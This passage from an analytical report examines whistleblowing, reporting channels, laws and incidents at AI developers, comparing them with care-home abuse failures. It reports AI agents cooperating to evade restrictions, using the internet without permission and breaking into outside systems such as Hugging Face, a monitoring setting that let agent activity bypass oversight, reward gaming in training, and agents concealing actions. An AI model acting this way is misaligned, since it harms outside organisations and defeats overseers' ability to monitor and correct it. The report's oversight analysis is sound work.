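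The grades also depend on how much the graders believed the companies' own claims. Google said in the survey that it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives a final outcome within 90. The Future of Life Institute still gave it zero on acknowledging reports within a week. Google may well meet these deadlines, but outsiders can't check because it hasn't published its policy.

A better whistleblowing policy also doesn't guarantee better treatment of people who speak up. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, calls the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable. But it criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars someone from criticising the company, and for suppressing dissent in other ways. Meta got a D+ for governance and accountability. Anthropic got the highest grade, a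 B, followed by OpenAI with a C.

### Safety frameworks and vague promises

Employees can report a breach of their company's safety rules only if the rules are clear enough for them to recognize one. A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for handling catastrophic risks from its most capable models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For governance, one researcher scored the frameworks first and two others reviewed the scores. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

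The governance score includes decision-making, audit, board oversight and risk culture, the part that bears most directly on whether staff speak up. The median score was 20%. Anthropic scored highest with 49%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Meta scored 15% and Google DeepMind 12%.

Google DeepMind received a low score despite ranking first in the whistleblowing comparison, probably because Stelling and colleagues read only the safety frameworks, while Google describes its reporting channels elsewhere. The low score suggests that the document setting out the safety rules gives staff little help with reporting a breach, but it doesn't prove that they have no way to report one.

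Vague rules are a bigger problem now that the law refers to them. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what would count as a violation. If a company promises to pause development "as appropriate" and then carries on, an employee can't easily tell whether it has broken the promise. Reporting could then fail at the "recognise" step, even if the hotline works perfectly. The problem is greater at Anthropic because its published reporting policy covers only breaches of such a framework.

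### Whether staff know and trust the channels

There is very little evidence on how reporting rules and channels work at AI developers, and most of it comes from AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish their policies. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* reports interviews with current and former employees of leading AI developers. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels, and thought dismissal less likely.

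The post doesn't give the number of interviews or explain how AIWI found the interviewees. Employees who agree to talk to a whistleblowing organisation are probably more worried than their colleagues, so it is unsurprising that all the interviewees supported publishing the policies. Their answers show that some insiders distrust the channels, but not what share of the workforce does.

AIWI has since developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. AIWI invites employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI to answer questions about their awareness of concerns, the barriers to speaking up and the channels they could use. It plans to publish a report. It tries to filter out impostors through the way it recruits people, questions that only insiders could answer, and checks for inconsistent responses.

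Taking part and naming an employer are both optional, so even a large response wouldn't reveal which company's staff are most afraid. AIWI also promises on the survey page that it collects no metadata, then says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch false entries. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but a nervous employee who reads both might still close the page, and AIWI would then miss one of the people it most needs to hear from.

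AIWI's case for caution rests partly on figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays some whistleblowers. Three-quarters of the successful whistleblowers had first raised the matter inside their company, while AIWI says 95% of documented retaliation cases involve people who reported internally. These figures describe different groups. If they described the same one, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not (95/75 divided by 5/25). But a company can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know they made, so the danger may come less from the internal channel than from the employer learning who complained.

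These evaluators aren't fully independent of one another, since the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both signed AIWI's campaign for published policies. Their agreement that companies disclose too little is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be, although anyone can check their scores against the published documents.

### State, federal and European law

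*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events. The state's governor requested the report after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

As AIWI describes the law, developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, tell officers and directors about reports every quarter, and remind employees of their rights each year. OpenAI's policy omits several of these commitments, though the company may honour them in practice. Monthly updates might spare employees the lack of news that distressed some of Calcraft's whistleblowers.

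SB 53 mainly protects "covered employees", whose work involves addressing critical safety risks. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that the vetoed bill had defined employees more broadly. SB 53 could leave out a new engineer on another team who happens to see something wrong, the equivalent of the students and junior staff who complained in the hospitals. OpenAI doesn't restrict who may use its anonymous line.

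New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and has since amended it. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states, so it gives a fair idea of the common model:

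| Question | Illinois law |
|---|---|
| What counts | "Critical safety incidents", including certain unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work |
| Deadline | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who is protected | Covered employees who disclose activities that violate the law |
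| Internal channel | Large developers must offer an anonymous one |
| Penalty for large developers | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* describes the deadlines, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the penalties and employee protections. Failing to report a critical safety incident can bring a fine. A $1 million fine is small for companies that spend billions of dollars a year on computing, so bad publicity may deter them more. Even a 24-hour deadline can't speed up the report of an incident that nobody has noticed, like the three that Anthropic eventually found in its old test logs.

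Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must assess the developer's internal controls, and the developer must publish a redacted report. If auditors compared internal reports with system logs, as the American inspectors compared nursing homes' reports with hospital claims, they could estimate how much goes unreported. An audit that only confirms a hotline exists would add little to what the policies already show.

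American federal law offers AI workers less protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with some bipartisan support, had not passed as of AIWI's January 2026 review. AI workers can sometimes use financial law instead. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that the SEC may pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The worker would have to present the danger as a financial offence, for instance by showing that the company misled investors about its safety testing.

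The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only inside the company and not to the SEC. OpenAI strongly encourages staff to raise concerns internally first, but an employee who stops there could miss out on this protection.

Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, told Transformer that conventional whistleblower protections cover disclosures of lawbreaking and might not easily cover warnings about catastrophic risks. Care staff rarely faced this problem because hitting a resident is plainly an assault, whereas an AI researcher may be worried about a model that has hurt nobody and breaks no rule.

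European law protects more people. The EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive covers current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and people who help someone to report. It applies to breaches of EU law, and the EU's AI Act contains its own provisions for whistleblowers. A researcher in Dublin may therefore have stronger rights than one doing the same job in Texas. According to Transformer, the EU also launched a secure tool for reporting AI companies in late 2025.

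Developers' support for these laws has been inconsistent. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that disclosures could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic backed SB 53, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law.

### Assessors inside the company

Reporting channels and legal protections help only when an employee has noticed a problem and is willing to report it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent assessors inside developers' offices, with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as the company's own risk teams.

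Two trials have taken place. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors its AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could route an agent's activity around all monitoring. Another fault had left some agents' calls unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of their work.

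The Anthropic trial is good evidence that outsiders can notice what insiders have missed. It is less clear what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix the faults, because METR's report describes no formal route for taking the matter further. Charnock and colleagues recommend one with several stages. Assessors would first give their findings to a named senior employee accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In exceptional cases, assessors would tell a government body. The paper leaves that last stage for later, since developers might refuse to host assessors who could report them to the state.

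For the first stage, the paper suggests someone like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who already receives employees' reports under the company's policy. If that officer misjudged a danger, warnings from staff and assessors would go no further until someone went to the board. Assessors who visit only occasionally might not learn until their next visit that nothing had changed. This is one reason to keep them there continuously, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Developers could remove sensitive details from the reports but not findings that merely embarrassed them.

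Assessors based permanently at an AI developer may fail to challenge the people they work with. In Staffordshire, professionals who had to keep working with the people running the homes did not stop pindown. The paper suggests having colleagues outside the company review the assessors' findings, and making assessors wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants work for a regulator, whereas assessors at AI developers would be there because the company had agreed to let them in. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly committed to hosting such assessors.

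Assessors would also interview staff. Employees of an AI developer who would never call a hotline might answer an assessor's direct question, just as the care team in Calcraft's study talked once a manager asked. They might instead move sensitive conversations to places where assessors can't see them. Staff may also reveal concerns in these interviews that they have not raised with management. Charnock and colleagues count this as a drawback, but it would be one of the main benefits for a developer that wants to know about its incidents.

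## Incidents and resignations at AI developers

AI developers' written policies describe how a report should move through the company, but outsiders can see what happens in practice only through a few incidents, dismissals and resignations, most of them at OpenAI or Anthropic. These cases can show that a reporting failure is possible, but not how common such failures are, and the main account often comes from the company.

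### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details of the company's technology from staff discussions. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Reporting therefore failed only at the last step of the chain, disclosure outside the company, because executives chose not to disclose. None of the four care-home mechanisms explains that choice. The announcement to the whole staff is also evidence against deviant norms and weak supervision, at least on this occasion. The case provides no evidence about mutual surveillance or inexperienced hiring.

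Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, sent its board a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, alleging that he had leaked information. He said he had already received a formal warning for going to the board, and that the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security.

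Nobody disputes that the memo reached the board, so the "tell" step worked. If Aschenbrenner is right about the rest, his dismissal was retaliation, and colleagues who heard about it had reason to keep quiet. Even then, the case would not be an example of mutual surveillance, which involves fear of colleagues, because the threat came from executives. If OpenAI is right, the case is irrelevant to all four mechanisms.

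Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in spring 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. AIWI puts the shares he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. It also cites a post on the web forum LessWrong reporting that such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life. When the terms became public in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by them and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not enforce the terms. The post reported only five publicly confirmed releases, though others may have been released without announcing it.

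These agreements silenced people who had already left, so they could keep an account from reaching outsiders but did not stop current employees from telling a manager. The closest equivalent in residential care is the confidential settlements that New Zealand institutions signed with complainants, and none of the four mechanisms covers them.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked developers to drop agreements that bar staff from criticising them over risks, to let staff take concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish anyone who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI pointed to its existing anonymous hotline. The four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names, while Neel Nanda, then at Google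 DeepMind, signed openly. This fits fear of reprisal at OpenAI, but five people are too few for a comparison between companies, and the letter doesn't show whether the anonymous signatories feared managers or colleagues. The letter is weak evidence against deviant norms as an explanation, because current insiders could still see something to object to. It isn't evidence for or against weak supervision or inexperienced hiring. AIWI thinks California's SB 53 addresses some of the letter's concerns but can't establish a direct link between the letter and the law.

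### Agents in other organisations' systems

The best-documented cases date from the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and then Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough detail to describe what happened at each stage.

| Stage | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations |
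|---|---|---|
| First sign | Late May: a team sees agents passing notes and using the internet without permission | April: a model enters an outside system and nobody notices |
| Next warning | 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test run on | None |
| First response | 5 July: staff open a security incident about a failed internal service | 23 July: staff begin a review and stop all hacking tests |
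| Company understands what happened | 20 July | 23–24 July |
| Affected organisations learn of it | Hugging Face detects the intrusion itself; OpenAI makes the link on 20 July | 27 July, from Anthropic |
| Public learns of it | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 30 July |

OpenAI's response in early July looks quick by the standards of a compromised server. On 5 July staff took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw the agents had used. Staff had reported the software flaw, but the more alarming fact was that the agents were cooperating to get round their restrictions. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

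OpenAI's explanation is that agents can behave in ways that don't fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. Winterbourne View had a similar difficulty with injuries from restraint, which could pass as accidents. At OpenAI, the scanning on 27 June came from a hacking test, so an alert that would have looked serious elsewhere had an apparently innocent explanation.

This is some evidence of deviant norms, but it is weaker than Vaughan's evidence from NASA, where the same decision recurred from launch to launch. OpenAI describes one clear decision of this kind, on 27 June, and doesn't say whether staff had let earlier tests continue after similar alerts. If its records showed five or six such decisions, the comparison would be much stronger.

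The July incident also offers partial evidence of weak supervision, because the leaders who handled it didn't understand what the agents were doing. However, they were not absent, and nothing suggests that they avoided a confrontation. OpenAI's account contains no sign of mutual surveillance. It also doesn't describe the experience of the staff involved, so it provides no evidence for or against inexperienced hiring.

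### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face learned of the break-in without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had detected and contained an intrusion by AI agents, hired outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement. The company didn't yet know which model had powered the agents.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The message could have been a bluff, but a much simpler explanation is that OpenAI did not yet know its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection only after an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in its own systems. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. By then,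 Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July may not have been a free choice. The victim had told the police and held evidence pointing to OpenAI, so the company could hardly expect to keep its part secret. Still, it disclosed its part within about a day of making the link, when it might have argued for several weeks of private investigation.

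OpenAI's first announcement didn't say what data was involved or how long the agents had access before anyone noticed, The Record noted. Four days later, Reuters reported that the agents had been loose for a week before the company noticed, according to *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI had called its first statement preliminary, and it may not have known these details on 21 July. The public learned about the late-May sighting and the June alert only on 26 August, from the company's technical report.

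The August report is better evidence against concealment than the July announcement. It disclosed that an OpenAI team had seen the message board in May and that on-call staff had let a test continue in June. Both facts embarrassed OpenAI, and Hugging Face could not have known either of them. Platformer points out that no rule required OpenAI to publish so much detail. But the company was under some outside pressure, since state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents and Alabama's sent it a subpoena that same week, as Sabin reports. Some of these facts might have come out later anyway.

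Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. OpenAI also doesn't explain whom the team told about the sighting in May, what the on-call staff knew about it, or whether anyone argued for stopping the run in June. These omissions are more serious for a study of reporting.

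The outside investigators could not fill this gap, because their job was to study the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, which excludes both the sighting in May and the alert that finally led OpenAI to discover what had happened. The investigators state that, apart from the exceptions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their work is therefore an independent check on OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but not on its account of what the employees did, which nobody outside the company has checked.

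After the incident, OpenAI shut down the research model that had led the attack and began drafting clearer escalation rules. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may well be true of this incident, which the company's engineers already understood when they made the estimate.

### Anthropic's search of its old tests

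Nobody noticed Anthropic's three incidents at the time. Six of the test runs that Anthropic later reviewed involved a break-in, and four of those affected the same organisation. The most serious exposed a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third when it published its account.

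Checking a few transcripts would probably have missed all six runs. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some risky tests as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It doesn't give the sample size. A random check of 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% check would have had about a 47% chance.

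The incidents are evidence of weak supervision only in the sense that nobody was watching closely enough, since there were no reports for managers to discourage or ignore. They did not involve deviant norms, mutual surveillance or inexperienced hiring.

Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence against concealment than OpenAI's July announcement. Two of the victims did not know anything had happened, no police force was investigating, and the only outsider likely to find out was the partner that had helped run the tests, so Anthropic could probably have kept the incidents secret. It published six days after finding them, though the admission was easier to make nine days after OpenAI's.

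Anthropic's later account describes a problem closer to NASA's. The company trains its models on many practice tasks, and automated monitors flag tasks where a model could earn a reward by cheating. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. Reviewers may have come to accept warnings as routine, which would be consistent with deviant norms. New tasks were also arriving faster than the company could check them, and anyone who sees many false alarms will dismiss some real ones. Anthropic suspects that flawed tasks contributed to the July incidents but hasn't shown it.

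The same account also contains evidence that supervision was not weak. In February 2026 staff saw signs that a model was gaming its rewards, and Anthropic discarded three days of training. In April it stopped all changes to its practice tasks for about a month so that staff could repair them. Timid or absent managers would probably not have accepted these disruptions. However, Anthropic chose which successes to describe, and it may have failed to act on other warnings.

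Containment can also fail without a company's culture playing any part. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. The institute has no products to sell, and it had given the model internet access on purpose. The care-home comparison is about how people respond to such incidents, and the institute made this one public.

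### The European Commission's inquiries

OpenAI and Anthropic may soon be legally required to answer more of these questions. In October 2026 the European Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting.

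The Commission is now preparing formal investigations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisation. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

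Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing, so it may not apply to them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

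The requests alone don't support or contradict any of the four mechanisms. The AI Office wanted more than the companies had volunteered, but a regulator may find a document too general even when the company isn't hiding anything. The replies could be much more useful, because if the Commission asks for the messages staff exchanged between late May and 5 July, it could learn whether the team that saw the message board warned anyone.

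### Dismissals, leaks and an unanswered warning

By early October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions them in its coverage of a different departure. The public details are not enough to tell whether the dismissals were retaliation. It would help to know what the information was, who received it, and whether the researchers had first raised a concern inside the company. A researcher could lose their job for mishandling sensitive information after passing a trade secret to a competitor or after sending a journalist evidence of an ignored danger.

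For now the dismissals neither support nor contradict any of the four mechanisms, but they could still discourage reporting. Morrison and Milliken suggest that a colleague's missed promotion can frighten staff, so the dismissal of three safety researchers probably can too, whatever the reason for it.

How a company traces a leak is more relevant to mutual surveillance. AIWI lists a case from February 2026 in which OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. The team compared news stories based on leaks with this material to work out which employees had seen the leaked information. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, including from the kind of theft Aschenbrenner warned about. Nothing published connects the tool with the three dismissals.

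The employer carries out this surveillance, not colleagues, but the tool searches what colleagues write to each other. The security team may find what an employee confides to a friend on Slack even if the friend tells no one. Staff who know this might avoid writing about a worrying incident, which would prevent a leak but also eliminate the "record" step.

A case at xAI comes closer to the failures in care homes. In September 2025 more than 30 current and former workers who label data for the company reported that its chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. AIWI adds that xAI's own safety team had raised concerns inside the company and that nobody acted on them. If so, staff noticed the problem, recognised it as wrong and told the company, and the process failed at the "act" stage. This would support weak supervision as an explanation and contradict deviant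 norms, because dozens of people could see that something was wrong. The case doesn't show whether staff feared their colleagues or lacked experience.

AIWI also points out that xAI made no reports in 2024 to the American centre that collects cases of child sexual abuse material, while other AI companies made 67,000 AI-related reports. xAI's lack of reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers the year before the workers' disclosure and AIWI doesn't say how much of this material xAI's systems produced or detected in 2024.

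### Two resignations

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned after three and a half years. He called the company's culture "broken" in an essay in The Atlantic and again in a radio interview (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). According to Bot Mutiny, which quotes the essay from TechCrunch, he argued that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error and then fixes them. He thinks this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable, and that AI developers should operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports.

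OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also listed improvements to its test environments, monitoring and work with outside evaluators.

Robinson complains that the company moves too fast and plans too little. The published extracts don't describe an incident that he reported and managers suppressed. Someone could resign over speed and poor planning even if the company answered every internal report promptly and honestly, so the resignation is not evidence of a suppressed report, and it has no bearing on mutual surveillance.

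Robinson does give evidence on inexperienced hiring, writing that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. If people from those industries are rare at OpenAI, it would be hard to test there whether they report concerns sooner than other recruits. But one employee can't know everyone's history in a large company, and a shortage of such recruits doesn't show that anyone there failed to report an incident.

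He also said he left instead of pressing for change because he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider large changes. Such overwork could weaken the "recognise" and "act" steps even if no one is afraid, and it resembles the pressure on the wards that Wardhaugh and Wilding described. The trial-and-error approach partly resembles NASA's acceptance of known risks, but OpenAI publicly defends it as "iterative deployment". Outsiders can therefore challenge it, which they could not do if only staff knew about it.

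Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". The accusation concerns the whole enterprise, not a particular incident that Anthropic failed to record or act on, so it supports none of the four mechanisms. It does show that one person who had worked for both companies had not come to accept their norms, which is slight evidence against the idea that researchers carry the industry's norms from job to job.

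### Staff fears about unreleased models

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report, summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with discussions inside the two companies. The interviewees described a split between researchers and executives over how fast to go. Some thought people could keep control of much stronger systems, while others wanted to pause the training of new ones.

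OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

If the article is accurate, it is evidence that deviant norms have not taken hold on this subject, because employees who still argue about whether their work is safe have not stopped noticing the danger. It is also evidence against a general climate of silence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that AI might destroy humanity within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. A nurse who said something comparable about Winterbourne View could not have expected that response from Castlebeck, the hospital's operator.

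However, discussing a general danger is easier than reporting a particular incident. In the statement, Hubinger did not accuse any colleague of breaking a rule or identify a test that someone should have stopped. An employee might talk freely about human extinction and still hesitate to write that a team leader had switched off monitoring. The Axios report is therefore weak evidence about the "tell" step, which is where mutual surveillance would cause harm. It contains no information about hiring inexperienced staff. It also doesn't clearly show weak supervision, because the executives who heard the concerns and kept developing stronger models may have listened carefully and disagreed.

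### Incidents that stay hidden

These cases became public because Hugging Face noticed an intruder, Anthropic searched its logs, someone told a newspaper about the 2023 hacker, and Kokotajlo gave up a claim to his shares. An incident would not appear here if its victims noticed nothing, nobody searched the logs, and witnesses kept quiet out of loyalty or fear, so a developer that had hidden ten such incidents would look the same as one that had none.

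In May 2026, before any of the summer's disclosures, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some cases had hidden what they did. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to internal models and non-public information. Someone had noticed these incidents, or at least kept the records that revealed them, and the companies let an outsider describe them, which is evidence against concealment by those four. The report doesn't show what they left out of the material they supplied, or what happens at developers that did not take part.

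Searching has also kept turning up more incidents, so the number known in July mostly reflected how little anyone had looked. By October OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had notified six Australian government sites, according to Bot Mutiny. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, believes that OpenAI's agents edited its wikis without approval and that their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

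Comparing companies by their number of scandals is unreliable. AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases and published 22, of which 16 came from anonymous insiders who had spoken to journalists. OpenAI accounts for six of those 16 and xAI for five. These companies may treat their staff worse than others do, or they may attract more reporters and have more employees willing to talk.

The missing cases also distort the comparison between mechanisms. An unrecognised incident often leaves a complete log that anyone can search later, as Anthropic did. When a witness is afraid to speak, somebody usually has a reason to keep the event out of the records as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 incidents go unreported because nobody recognised them and another 50 because witnesses were afraid. If 40% of the first group come to light but only 4% of the second, the public will learn of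 20 unrecognised incidents and two that witnesses were afraid to report. Fear would seem to explain 9% of the failures when it had caused half. Published cases from AI developers contain several failures of recognition and no clear example of mutual surveillance, but outsiders would see roughly the same pattern whether or not colleagues were informing on one another.

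## How staff, victims and records differ at AI developers

Published cases can't show how often fear keeps staff quiet at AI developers, but their working conditions offer some indirect evidence. If the conditions that silenced care workers are absent, the care-home model is less convincing. Anthropic is a useful comparison with the group home in South East London because it has published an unusual amount about its workforce. Information about OpenAI fills some of the gaps, mainly on pay.

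### Pay and prospects

The London home set recruits to work without training, so managers could quickly replace a worker who complained.

Anthropic would find it much harder to replace a researcher. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, puts the company's revenue at $6.6 million per employee, only slightly below the chipmaker Nvidia's. Much of that revenue depends on rented computers, but the figure suggests how much losing a good team could cost. In the papers for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it is "highly dependent" on its founders, senior managers and key technical employees, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026). Such filings list almost every conceivable risk, so the warning is weak evidence by itself. But rising pay also suggests that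 AI engineers are hard to replace. Walker, in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, reports that their pay rose by more than 30% in a year, while the average startup employee hired in 2025 received a much smaller package than one hired in 2022.

A researcher who falls out with a manager can therefore probably find another well-paid job, which should make silence less likely, but people who can leave may still not report problems. More than 42% of direct support staff in Connecticut left their jobs each year, yet group homes there still failed to report some possible abuse. Someone with other job offers may resign quietly because it is easier than an argument. A developer could check for this by comparing the concerns people raise in exit interviews with the reports they made while employed.

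Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, had less to lose than an employee. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, Labenz says he worried that the testing project was too small and that the model's safety measures didn't work. After consulting friends, he took his concerns to OpenAI's board, and he says the company dismissed him from the project because of it. The case rests on one person's account, but it fits the idea that independence makes people more willing to speak up, and suggests that it doesn't make the recipient more receptive.

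### Shares, secrecy and belief in the mission

High pay can also discourage reporting. Fore (2026) reports that OpenAI's stock-based compensation averages $1.5 million per employee, across a workforce of about 4,000. A few very large packages may have raised that average, so the typical employee probably receives less. Employees usually earn their shares over four years and lose the unearned part if they leave. Someone with a $1.5 million grant who left halfway through would lose $750,000.

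Care workers have no unearned shares to lose, but they may fear losing a month's wages more than a researcher fears losing a fortune on paper. At an AI developer, recent recruits probably have the most to fear, because they have earned few of their shares and may not have savings from an earlier job. The care model predicts that newcomers will object most if deviant norms suppress reporting, but the fear of losing unearned shares would make them object least. Both effects could operate at once, and the number of reports from newcomers would then look unremarkable. A developer could separate the effects by comparing newcomers who hold large grants with those who hold small ones.

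Employees who leave within their first year usually get no shares, but Walker reports that OpenAI has dropped this rule. With a $1.5 million grant earned in equal monthly parts over four years, someone dismissed after 11 months would once have left with nothing and would now keep about $344,000. OpenAI presumably made the change to attract recruits, but it also gives new employees one less reason to keep quiet, because they would lose less money if they were dismissed for speaking up.

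Confidentiality terms make silence more likely because they restrict whom a worried employee can ask for advice. Calcraft's whistleblower phoned her mother and a former employer before taking her complaint outside the organisation. A researcher who described an unreleased model to a former employer could be breaking a contract. AIWI's Third Opinion service finds independent experts who answer insiders' questions anonymously, without requiring them to reveal confidential information or name their employer. These experts can help with general questions, but they can't make sense of some incidents without the details the employee has to leave out.

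Belief in the company's purpose could make staff more or less likely to report incidents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and requires it to balance that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests. An employee who objects to a dangerous test can appeal to that purpose. But people who think their employer is doing vital work may also excuse serious wrongdoing, as staff did in the children's homes that recorded abuse as treatment. There is no evidence on which effect is larger.

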